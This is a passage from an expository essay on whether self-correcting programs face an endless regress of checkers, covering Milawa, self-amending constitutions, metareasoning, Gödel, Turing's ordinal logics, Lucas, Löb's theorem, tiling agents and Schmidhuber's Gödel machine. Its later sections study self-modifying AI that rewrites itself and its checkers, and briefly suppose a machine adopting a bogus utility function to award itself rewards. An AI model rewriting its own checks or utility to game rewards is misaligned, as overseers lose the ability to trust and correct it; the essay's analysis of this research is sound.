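These replacements cannot add to what Milawa can prove. Proving fidelity requires comparing the new checker with the original, not showing that the original proves only truths, so it avoids the limit Löb's theorem places on what a system can prove about its own soundness. But the method would be only partly useful for correction, because a new checker could accept nothing that the old one would reject. The sorting program could use it to replace the checker that ignores missing numbers with a stricter one. If its checker wrongly rejected every list with a repeated number, though, the program could never install one that accepted 1, 3, 3.

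No earlier checker approves the first checker in Milawa's chain. The project's website, Milawa, describes this original checker as short enough for people to verify by the "social process" of mathematics. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in the 1970s that mathematicians' trust in proofs depends on such social mechanisms, which proofs about programs almost totally lack. Davis in effect responded by keeping the part that people have to read very short.

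Many careful people read the kernel and missed two bugs, which Davis and Magnus Myreen found when they verified it with a different prover, HOL4. One was an omission from a table of how many inputs each function takes. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both bugs appeared in Davis's printed dissertation. Davis and Myreen concluded that formal verification finds bugs better than careful reading does. They saw no way to use the bugs to prove a false statement, so a checker can contain faults and still give only correct verdicts.

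Davis and Myreen also verified Jitawa, the program that runs Milawa's code on the processor. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true statements. They then listed what a "thoroughgoing skeptic" could still doubt. HOL4, or the software and hardware it ran on, might have a fault. The model of the processor might be inaccurate. The operating system almost certainly has bugs. The definitions in the theorem might not mean quite what Davis and Myreen intended. They pointed out that similar doubts could be raised about any other checker. The second prover still made a difference, because for Milawa to be unsound despite the theorem, one of these other things would also have to be wrong, in a way that happened to hide Milawa's fault.

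### A constitution that changes its own amending clause

Something checks or runs the correcting rules in all these designs, but a separate puzzle is whether a correcting rule may correct itself. Turing compared a machine's changing rules to the Constitution of the United States but did not pursue the comparison. Article V sets out how to amend the Constitution, usually by a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. Lawyers have asked whether Americans could use Article V to amend Article V.

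The legal philosopher Alf Ross raised this question about Denmark's constitution in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). Article 88 requires two successive parliaments, and then the voters, to approve an amendment. Suppose the Danes follow this procedure to replace Article 88 with a rule that makes amendment easier. According to Ross, the new rule is valid only if its validity follows from the old one. But the old rule allows amendment only by the difficult procedure, so a conclusion that allows an easier one would contradict the premise. He also thought a rule could not meaningfully refer to itself.

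Ross proposed an unwritten norm above Article 88 rather than conclude that the article was unchangeable. Under this norm, people must obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Nobody can amend this norm, so Ross ended the regress with an unchanging level.

H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of Ross's argument in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). He agreed that a law about nothing except itself would be empty, but a clause on how to amend every article, including itself, has plenty of other content. The contradiction disappears if the rules include dates, so that the old procedure is in force until the change and the new one afterwards. One of Turing's own examples works this way, though he used it to explain repeated instructions. A mother puts up a notice telling her son Tommy to call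 at the cobbler's every morning for her shoes, and to destroy the notice once he has them. The notice provides for its own removal without paradox.

Peter Suber, who studied self-amendment, thought that an amended clause is law because officials and citizens accept it as law, whether or not a logician can derive it from the old one.

A repairer can rewrite itself in the same way, by finishing its successor before the successor takes over. But Suber's solution is harder to apply to programs. An amending clause is valid if enough people accept it, even if it is a bad one, whereas a repairer that drops repeated numbers gives wrong results even if everybody accepts it. The legal answers show how a rule of change can have authority over itself, but the owner of a program also needs to know that the change was correct.

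### Deciding how long to decide

Another version of the regress would arise even if every rule were sound. Checking takes time, so a program has to decide whether another check is worthwhile. That decision also takes time, so the program might first consider whether to make it, and so on.

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action whose value is the improvement it is likely to bring to the program's final choice, minus the loss from the delay. The program keeps computing while some available computation has a positive value, and then acts. Suppose the delay from each check loses 1 unit and catching a fault saves 100. If a check has a 2 per cent chance of catching a fault, its expected benefit is 2 units, so the program should run it. If the next check has only a 0.5 per cent chance, its expected benefit is 0.5 units, so the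 program should stop checking.

Working out these values exactly could take more computation than the checks themselves. Russell and Wefald therefore used rough estimates, for example by assuming that the program would do at most one more computation before acting. The programmer has already decided that the program will use these estimates, so the program does not deliberate about it, and the regress ends at a fixed rule. The owner has to trust that the rule is good enough, and sometimes it is not. If a fault shows up only when the results of two checks are compared, each check may look worthless on its own, and the program will stop too soon.

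The economist Barton Lipman kept the infinite hierarchy in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). A person chooses among actions, among ways of choosing actions, among ways of choosing those ways, and so on. Lipman gave mathematical conditions under which the hierarchy has a limit, or fixed point, where a further level of choice adds nothing new. The idea of choosing well at every level can therefore be coherent. But the result describes a choice and gives a computer no method for reaching the limit, so its practical use depends on whether the conditions hold and whether a program can get close enough.

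### Certainty and reliability

The regress of checkers is vicious for an owner who will rely on a rule only if another rule, already certain, has certified it. Even a finite chain of checkers cannot meet this demand, because nothing has certified the last checker. The hardware, des Rivières's G, Milawa's original checker and Russell and Wefald's estimates would all fail for this reason.

Suppose the owner requires only that the program get fewer than one list in a million wrong. If it sorts three million randomly chosen lists without a mistake, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that it meets this standard for lists of the same kind. The random-product test can judge the outputs, and its small chance of missing an error hardly affects the figure. This evidence does not require another checker to have approved the program.

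Small risks can also add up to a tolerable total. Suppose there is at most one chance in 1,000 that a prover's original checker is unsound, and each of ten replacements has at most one chance in 10,000 of introducing a fault. The chance of a fault in the series is then at most two in 1,000. If the replacements never stopped and each added the same risk, this limit would keep rising until it guaranteed nothing. If each added half the risk of the one before, the total would stay small however many there were. An endless series therefore threatens reliability only if the risks do not shrink fast enough.

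The objector can reply that these estimates may also be wrong. The test lists may be unlike the lists that people actually sort, or the result checker may miss the same errors that the worker makes. Voting among unreliable parts has a similar weakness if the parts fail together. These are good reasons to look for different kinds of evidence, but the owner does not have to answer every doubt before running the program. A correction needs another if it has gone wrong, or if the remaining risk is serious enough to justify a further check. Premise 3 is true, but premise 4 does not follow from it. Davis and Myreen stopped after about four person-years of work on Milawa and Jitawa, with their list of possible doubts still open.

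## Adding a missing truth to a system, again and again

A program may have endless room for improvement even if all its rules are sound. In the best-studied case, which comes from mathematical logic, each version is a system for proving statements about whole numbers, and the next version can prove some true statement that it cannot.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system has axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving other statements from them. It is consistent if no statement has both a proof and a disproof, and complete if every statement in its language has one or the other.

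In 1931 Gödel published two theorems about the limits of such systems. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, states them for "reasonable" systems, meaning consistent ones that contain some basic arithmetic and have axioms that a computer could list. No reasonable system is complete, and no reasonable system proves its own consistency. (Gödel's original proof of the first theorem assumed slightly more than consistency. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption.)

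Gödel gave every proof a code number, so that a sentence about numbers can also be a sentence about proofs. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If there were a proof of G, the system could prove that this proof exists. That would disprove G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. The system can reproduce this reasoning and prove "If this system is consistent, then G." If it could prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

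### Is a gap a fault?

A system that proves many truths about numbers and no falsehoods is faultless if the standard is to prove nothing false. No reasonable system meets the standard of proving every truth.

The sorting program can have a gap of this kind. Suppose its checker approves a worker only after proving, in a system L, that the worker sorts every list correctly. Now consider a worker that first computes the length of the list. If the length is the code number of a proof in L that 0 = 1, the worker returns the list in reverse order. Otherwise, it sorts the list. If L is consistent, no such proof exists, so the worker sorts every list correctly. But proving this in L would amount to proving in L that L is consistent, so the checker never approves the worker.

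The owner has lost a sound worker but has not acquired a faulty one, and nobody would write the lost worker for any other reason. If someone adds to L the axiom that L is consistent, the checker can approve this worker, but the programmer can then write another that looks for contradictions in the larger system.

Filling a gap carelessly is more dangerous than leaving it. Since L proves neither G nor its negation, a repairer could add the negation as an axiom without causing a contradiction. The new system would prove something false, and checking only for contradictions would never reveal the error.

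### Turing's series of systems

In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing investigated how much one could prove by repeatedly adding missing truths. The simplest version adds to L the axiom that L is consistent. The resulting system, stage 1, cannot prove its own consistency, so we add that as an axiom to get stage 2, and so on. Turing used stronger axioms, adding "If L proves F, then F" for every sentence F. When F is a false equation, such as 0 = 1, this axiom amounts to the consistency of L.

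We can then combine the axioms of all these stages into one system. This system is still reasonable, so it cannot prove its own consistency, and we can add the statement that it is consistent as a new axiom. We need ordinals to number the stages from here on.

Ordinals number the places in a list that may continue after infinitely many items. For example, we can list the even numbers in order and then the odd numbers: 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, … The even numbers take places 0, 1, 2 and so on. Infinitely many items come before the number 1, so its place is ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal, and the number 3 is at ω + 1. We can't keep stepping backwards forever in such a list. From 3 we can go back to 1, and from there to an even number such as 1,000, but only 500 numbers come before that.

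The combined system is stage ω. It has infinitely many axioms, so a statement that it is consistent has to identify them by a finite rule. The rule depends on a *notation* for the ordinal ω, in effect a program that generates the earlier stages. Two notations can generate the same axioms and still give consistency statements with very different consequences.

### A proof that assumes its conclusion

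Turing proved a completeness theorem for sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can test any single number for P. For every true sentence of this form, there is a notation that leads to a proof of it at stage ω + 1. This looks like a way around Gödel's first theorem, because G also has this form, with P being the property of not being the code number of a proof of G.

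A simplified version of the proof shows what is wrong. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but a computer can test any particular number. We can describe the axioms of stage ω by a rule that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards. If the nth one is the sum of two primes, the rule lists the axioms of stage n. Otherwise, it lists "0 = 1".

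If the conjecture is true, this rule lists exactly the right axioms. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that the system given by the rule is consistent. If some even number failed the test, the rule would list "0 = 1" and the system would be inconsistent. The new axiom therefore implies that every even number passes, which proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines.

But we have to know that the conjecture is true before we can know that the rule describes stage ω. If the conjecture is false, the rule describes an inconsistent system, which proves everything, including the conjecture. In Turing's own proof, a number that fails the test leads to a stage that is its own successor. The system at that stage has axioms stating that its own theorems are true, and Gödel's argument shows that such a system is inconsistent.

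Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value" for finding proofs. He added that it could be used to prove Fermat's last theorem, but only by choosing a notation that already assumed Fermat's theorem was true. In a letter to Newman, he said the result at least ruled out certain kinds of incompleteness theorem about his systems.

No machine can make the choice in general, because Turing also proved that there is no general method for recognising notations for ordinals. If there were, a machine could list all the notations and combine them into one for an ordinal larger than any on the list, which contradicts the list being complete.

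This result fitted the purpose of the thesis, which was to confine intuition to a single kind of step, the judgment that an expression is a notation for an ordinal. By intuition Turing meant judging without conscious reasoning that something is true. He distinguished it from ingenuity, which finds a useful sequence of steps. A machine can replace ingenuity by going through all possible proofs until it finds the right one. Turing acknowledged that intuitive judgments are often but not always correct.

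A program can follow any notation that someone gives it. But the stages it reaches form one reasonable system, which is also missing a truth. Walsh points out that one might hope to prove every truth of Turing's form by using only "natural" notations, those with no conjecture hidden in them. Nobody has a precise definition of "natural", so this hope is not yet a conjecture that anyone could prove.

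### Feferman's extension

Turing expected his series to prove more complicated truths as well, such as those of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that…" The statement that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that Turing's series does not prove all such truths, but that a series with stronger axioms proves every truth of arithmetic.

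Each of Turing's axioms covers a single sentence, while each of Feferman's covers infinitely many. Feferman's axioms have the form "For every number n, if the system proves that n has property Q, then n has Q." The difference matters because a system may prove that 0 has Q, that 1 has Q, and so on for each number, without being able to prove that every number has Q.

The difficulty still lies in the choice of notation, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) show with a short proof in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. They turn a sentence into an ordering of numbers that a computer can calculate, and that contains an endless descending sequence exactly when the sentence is false. Adding Feferman's axioms stage by stage along this ordering eventually yields the sentence, but only someone who knows that the sentence is true can know that the ordering is legitimate.

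Feferman needed very large ordinals. Pakhomov and colleagues show that, with a less restrictive kind of notation, ω + 1 is enough for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", and that more complicated sentences need larger ordinals. No single notation works for all truths, even those of Turing's simple form, because such a notation would give a reasonable system without the gap that Gödel's theorem requires.

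### Lucas's argument against machines

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued from these gaps that the mind is not a machine. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that the sentence is true, so the person's mind is not that machine.

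In a retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He used Gödel's because it shows that the Gödel sentence is true as well as unprovable.

An obvious response is to build a machine that adds its own Gödel sentences. Lucas called the part that does this a "Gödelizing operator" and replied that adding it makes a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. The operator may add infinitely many axioms, but it must follow some finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to the system with that rule. In Turing's series, the operator takes the machine to stage ω, and Lucas points to a truth that it cannot prove until stage ω + 1.

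Turing had remarked that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas thought this missed the point, since the question was whether any single machine could do everything a mind can. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. The opponent may then modify the machine, but must eventually stick to one.

Lucas also claimed that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which would never lead to a contradiction. He also wrote that if the machine chose its provisional axioms by definite rules, Gödel's method would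 apply to those rules as well.

The first objection has a good answer for sentences of the form "every number has property P". The machine can accept such a sentence until it finds a number without P, then reject the sentence permanently. Its verdict changes at most once and ends up right, even if the sentence is G. But the machine cannot mark an acceptance as final, because a counterexample might still turn up.

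A weaker form of the second objection remains. A sentence S can state that the machine will never permanently accept S. If the machine permanently accepts only truths, then S is true and the machine never permanently accepts it. But S is more complicated than G, and missing it does not undo any correction the machine has made.

### Replies to Lucas

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, replied in the late 1960s that the contest between people and machines depends on naming ordinals. A machine can add Gödel sentences through every stage for which it has a notation. To beat it, a person has to name a larger ordinal, and Good saw no reason to think people could always do this better than machines. Turing's result supports him, because no method for recognising notations works in general, whether a person or a machine applies it.

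Lucas's game suggests an answer, since the person needs only a way to go one step beyond the machine the opponent has proposed, not a method for all ordinals. But to know that the resulting sentence is true, the person must know that the machine's system is consistent. With a complicated notation, that may be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics, as the Goldbach example shows.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this objection in its simplest form in 1960. He pointed out that a person can prove only that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas could establish at most that if people are machines of this kind, they cannot find out which machines they are.

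Lucas had accepted in his paper that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency, though he thought people could still give good informal arguments for it. He also held that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, and can resolve to remove any contradiction they find. But this resolve does not show that no contradictions remain. Lucas mentioned that the ordinary conception of sets seemed natural to everyone until it turned out to be inconsistent.

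He later added that the person could take the opponent's word for the machine's consistency, since an inconsistent machine would not be a model of a mind. That gives the opponent some reason to vouch for the machine's consistency, but the opponent may be wrong. A machine could also take somebody's word for the consistency of its present system and add it as an axiom, which is the first step in Turing's series.

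Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people reject most statements and regard their contradictions as mistakes. He considered a machine designed to hide its inconsistency, for example by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He found this arbitrary, and said that a reasonable person who traces a contradiction to an axiom gives up the axiom altogether. His criticism of that design is fair, but a machine could also give up the axiom.

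The physicist Roger Penrose, who defended a version of the argument from 1989 onwards, set human mistakes aside because mathematicians can correct them. He based the argument instead on the results that mathematicians would regard as beyond doubt. The argument therefore depends on an ideal outcome of correction, and it is unclear how anyone could know that correction had reached it. Most logicians and philosophers think the argument fails, though they disagree about where.

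### Self-criticism without an extra part

In his paper, Lucas comes closest to the regress of self-correction when he discusses self-consciousness. He wrote that a conscious being who knows something also knows that he knows it, and knows that he knows that, and so on for as long as anyone asks. He did not consider this regress vicious, since people stop asking because the questions seem pointless, not because the answers run out. He also did not think it required an endless series of selves, each watching the one below.

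Lucas argues that a conscious mind can criticise itself, and that "no extra part is required to do this". A machine, he says, can "consider" its own performance in a manner of speaking, but it cannot take the result into account without becoming another machine, the old one with a new part.

The recursion theorem shows, however, that a program can examine its own text without an extra part. It does need an extra axiom to prove its Gödel sentence. Whether adding one makes it a different machine depends on what we count as the machine. If we mean the changeable rules, the machine is new after every addition, but a person who accepts a new principle changes in the same way. If we mean the fixed rule that makes the additions, the machine stays the same throughout, and it has a Gödel sentence of its own that it never proves.

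Lucas did not prove that minds lack such a gap. He wrote that the power of self-criticism is inherent in our idea of a conscious mind, which is a claim about a concept. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, though other people can see that it is true and assert it consistently.

### Completeness and correction

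Every stage of Turing's series is a finished system. Its theorems remain theorems at all later stages, so a mathematician can use stage 1 without waiting for stage 2. Whether L proves only truths depends on its own axioms and rules, and adding later systems does not change that. The series is therefore an obstacle only for someone who wants a complete system rather than just a sound one.

The additions also do not correct errors in L. Each stage keeps all the axioms of the stages before it, so if L has a false axiom, every later system has it too. If L is inconsistent, the added statement that L is consistent is false. To correct L, somebody has to change or remove an axiom, and Gödel's theorems do not imply that this must go on forever. A system with one false axiom may need only one correction, even though it will always leave some truths unproved.

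An owner could still create an obstacle by refusing to use any system until it had proved its own consistency. No reasonable system would pass this test, but an inconsistent one would, because it proves everything, including that it is consistent.

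## Whether a program can prove that its corrected version is sound

No reasonable system can prove its own consistency, but an owner could make a demand that sounds milder, that the program rewrite itself only after proving that its successor will be sound. If the proof covered everything the successor would ever do, including its later rewrites, nobody would have to check the successor afterwards, and the regress of checkers would end with the first proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such proofs much harder to get than one would expect.

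### Löb's theorem

Suppose again that the sorting program's checker proves things in the system L. People use L because they believe that, for any statement S, if L proves S, then S is true. According to Löb's theorem, L can prove "If L proves S, then S" for a particular S only if it can prove S itself.

The argument uses a sentence C that states, "If L proves C, then S." Gödel's method of constructing sentences about their own provability produces C. Suppose that L proves "If L proves S, then S."

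1. If L had a proof of C, that proof would be a finite text that L could verify, so L would also prove "L proves C."
2. C states that S follows from "L proves C", so L would then prove S.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only facts about proofs that L can establish. L therefore proves "If L proves C, then L proves S."
4. Together with what we supposed at the start, this gives a proof in L of "If L proves C, then S."
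5. That sentence is C, so L does prove C.
6. By steps 1 and 2, L proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", the principle "If L proves S, then S" means that L is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second theorem, that L can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, but this limit is not enough to avoid the problem. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

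### A program that rejects its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked out what the theorem means for programs that build their own successors. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision procedure approves building very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the sorting program may install a new worker only after proving in L that the worker sorts every list correctly. This causes no special difficulty, because the proof is about one fixed text. But suppose the owner now offers a faster version of the whole program, including the checker and the repairer. The faster version will also install its own workers only after proving in L that each one is sound. Before handing over control, the present program has to prove in L that its successor will install only sound workers.

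1. It reads the successor's text and proves that the successor installs a worker only after finding a proof in L that the worker is sound.
2. Therefore, for every worker W, if the successor installs W, then L proves that W is sound.
3. For every worker W, if L proves that W is sound, then W is sound.
4. Therefore, every worker that the successor installs is sound.

Löb's theorem blocks step 3. Consider a worker that returns every list in descending order. If L could prove "If L proves that this worker is sound, then it is sound", then by the theorem L would also prove that the worker is sound. But L can prove that the worker is unsound by computing its output on the list 1, 2, so L would be inconsistent.

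The argument does not depend on any difference between the two programs, so it also applies to an exact copy. The program uses a worker once it has proved the worker sound, but under this rule it cannot hand its job to a copy that follows the same rule.

The program could avoid step 3 by working out in advance which workers the successor will install and proving each of them sound. But then the successor would add nothing to what the present program had already done. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, which is that a program should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Milawa's method also avoids step 3, because it proves only that a new checker accepts nothing the original would reject.

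### Successors that get weaker

L cannot prove step 3 about itself, but a stronger system can prove it about L. In Feferman's version of Turing's series, each stage has axioms stating that whatever the previous stage proves about every number is true. A program that reasons in stage 3 can therefore approve a successor that reasons in stage 2. That successor can approve one in stage 1, which can approve one in L. The program that reasons in L cannot approve a successor that also reasons in L, so the chain ends after three rewrites unless the owner accepts systems even weaker than L.

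Starting at stage 1,000 allows a thousand rewrites. A program that starts at stage ω can approve a successor at any finite stage, but if it picks stage 1,000,000, only a million more rewrites are possible before the chain reaches L. Starting at a larger ordinal does not remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successors also lose mathematical ability on the way down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. If L is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, it can prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Stage 1 of Feferman's series can prove it for all heights. A program that moves from stage 1 to L therefore can no longer prove that some processes always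 stop, and a program checker needs proofs of this kind.

The objection predicted that correction would never end, but a program that follows this rule stops correcting itself too soon.

### Keeping the successors strong

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain of successors without letting their strength fall below a minimum. They considered both technical results rather than designs for real programs.

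One approach uses an *infinitely descending* series of systems, L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on. Each contains a base system L, plus axioms of the form "If the next system proves F, then F." A program that reasons in L₀ could approve a successor that reasons in L₁, which could approve one that reasons in L₂, and so on forever. The simplest version fails because the systems differ only in their subscripts, so raising every subscript by one turns a proof in L₀ into a proof in L₁. L₀ can prove that this always works, and therefore that L₁ proves whatever L₀ proves. Since L₀ also has the axiom "If L₁ proves F, then F" for every F, it can prove "If L₀ proves F, then F." By Löb's theorem, L₀ then proves every statement.

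The repair is to give system n the axioms about the next system only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory. L₀ can check any particular number by calculation. But it cannot prove that every number meets the condition, because that would prove set theory consistent, so the trick of raising the numbers no longer works.

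The drawback is that L₀ proves a false theorem. L₀ can still prove that *if* every number passed, there would be a contradiction, so it proves that some number fails. That would mean set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. An owner might reasonably hesitate to hand over a checker whose logic contains a known error, even one that never affects a sorted list. In the same year, Benja Fallenstein found a descending series of sound systems, but each proves only that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving that the next system's theorems are true.

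The other method, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single system with an extra symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. The system has axioms stating that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. If a successor proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for the next κ − 1.

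These axioms are consistent because they are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they are true because they never apply. If they are true when κ is 5, everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, so the axioms are also true when κ is 6. The same reasoning works for every later number. An owner looking at the program from outside can therefore set κ to a billion and conclude that the program is safe for about a billion steps.

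The program cannot prove even that κ is greater than 0, and all its conclusions about its successors depend on that condition. Some readers inferred that the chain must end when a program finds out that κ has reached 0. A commenter on the LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* replied that such a program never finds out anything about κ and can always build another program like itself. That seems right, but it leaves κ without a clear meaning. κ doesn't describe the program or its surroundings, so it is hard to say what a program would believe if it accepted these axioms.

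In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) tentatively proposes that the parent try to prove that proofs of safety will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. Payor notes that somebody had suggested this thirteen years earlier. For the sorting program, it would roughly mean stopping at step 2, which L can prove. An owner who believes that L is sound can then take step 3 without a proof in L.

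The exact wording of such a rule matters. Suppose that, to allow proofs about later proofs, the rule says a change passes if it is sound or if L proves that it passes. Then if L proves that a change passes, the change passes. L can prove this implication for every change, so by Löb's theorem L proves that every change passes, including one that makes the worker sort in descending order.

### Being confident instead of certain

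Löb's theorem applies to proof, but a program might settle for a high probability that its corrected version is sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper treats these probabilities as the prices of bets. The program is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against it while risking only a limited amount.

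A logical inductor satisfies a version of the principle that L cannot prove about itself. Roughly, it expects its probabilities to change only for good reasons. Suppose we ask it for the probability of a statement, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above 95 per cent. After it has run for long enough, its answer will be about 95 per cent or higher, even if it currently assigns the statement a low probability.

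A self-referential sentence shows how this avoids a contradiction. Let P be the sentence "The program will later assign P a probability below 0.5." If we tell the program that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, it should disagree with its future self and answer that P is almost certainly false, because 0.5 is not below 0.5. If we tell it only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it answers roughly 0.5. The theorem on self-trust uses this less precise kind of condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the same limitation as the present program having only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

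These results hold only after a long enough time, and a program may have to decide about a successor before then. They also leave some risk, which can add up over many changes. A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so the program still needs a rule for acting on them and a reason to keep that rule.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent would want to keep its decision rule. The agent chooses whatever it expects to have the best results, without having to prove anything about its successors. It trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to change that version. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to this kind of reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

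Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan for every situation in advance. For any plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

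An agent that decides one step at a time can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it does better to press red this time too, although pressing green both times would earn the most. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself as one that plans both choices together.

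The main theorem rules out problems of this kind by assumption. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to a single situation and cannot force further modifications. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent knows how good its future choice will be, or overestimates it, before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace that assumption. In its version, the agent either accepts a limited standard of optimality or has to explore its environment.

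These theorems also bear only indirectly on self-correction. They give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, so they could help a repaired program keep its repairs. But a program with a bad standard might satisfy the same conditions and keep it. If the sorting program judged lists only by whether they were in ascending order, it would have no reason to start checking for missing numbers.

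### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Ozkural cited this design to Syropoulos and called it a good theoretical model, though he conceded that there was no empirical proof that such systems would achieve human-like intelligence.

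The initial software consists of a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. They run on a computer with a single life divided into separate time steps. A utility function defines success, for example as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher starts with axioms about the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, the environment, the utility function and the machine's own initial program. It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. Including the program's text in these axioms creates no regress, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

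The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by using special instructions that add an axiom, apply a rule of logic or record an observation of the machine's memory, so they cannot add an invalid step. The instruction for recording observations lets the machine learn a result by running a program instead of deducing it. This instruction has no effect if reading a value would change it, as may happen with a counter that the reading procedure uses.

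Along with each proof, the searcher stores a proposed rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The machine runs switchprog only if the last line of the proof has this form:

*utility if the machine switches at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t*

Time t has to be slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time. If t has already passed when the check finishes, the machine does not switch. If it does switch, switchprog can rewrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts that belong to the hardware.

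Suppose a Gödel machine sorts lists, gets one unit of reward for each correct list, and has a million steps left to run. Its present worker takes 100 steps per list, and a proposed worker takes 50. If installing the new worker takes 1,000 steps, the machine could sort 19,980 lists with it and 10,000 with the old one. The required proof must also show that switching now is better than letting the searcher keep running, counting everything the searcher might find later, such as a worker that takes only 10 steps per list.

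By Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*, any rewrite that the machine carries out is better than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. "Globally optimal" here does not mean that the new program is the best possible one.

People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine also needed a level to improve how it improves itself, another level above that, and so on. He replied that one level is enough, because the proof required for a rewrite already covers all the later rewrites it affects. He gave a similar answer to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that assigned it enormous rewards. It could do so only after proving that the change was good by its present utility function.

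This also answers two of Syropoulos's questions. A rewrite is useful if it raises the utility the programmer defined, and the machine recognises a proof by how its instructions built the proof. The rule for recognising proofs can change, but only after a proof that is valid under the old rule.

### What the optimality theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes consistency, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. If an axiom gives the wrong running time for a hardware instruction, the machine could find a valid proof that a rewrite is useful, carry it out, and perform worse. Consistency is enough if the axioms are true and the comparison is a finite calculation whose result they can prove, since a system that proved the wrong answer would also prove the right one and so be inconsistent. For more general statements about the future, the owner needs the axioms to prove only true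 statements.

Schmidhuber recognised that real hardware makes errors, and suggested that a realistic version of the machine should prove statements about probabilities. Someone still has to choose the probabilities for the hardware and the environment. The utility function is also an assumption, and the machine has no other standard by which to judge it.

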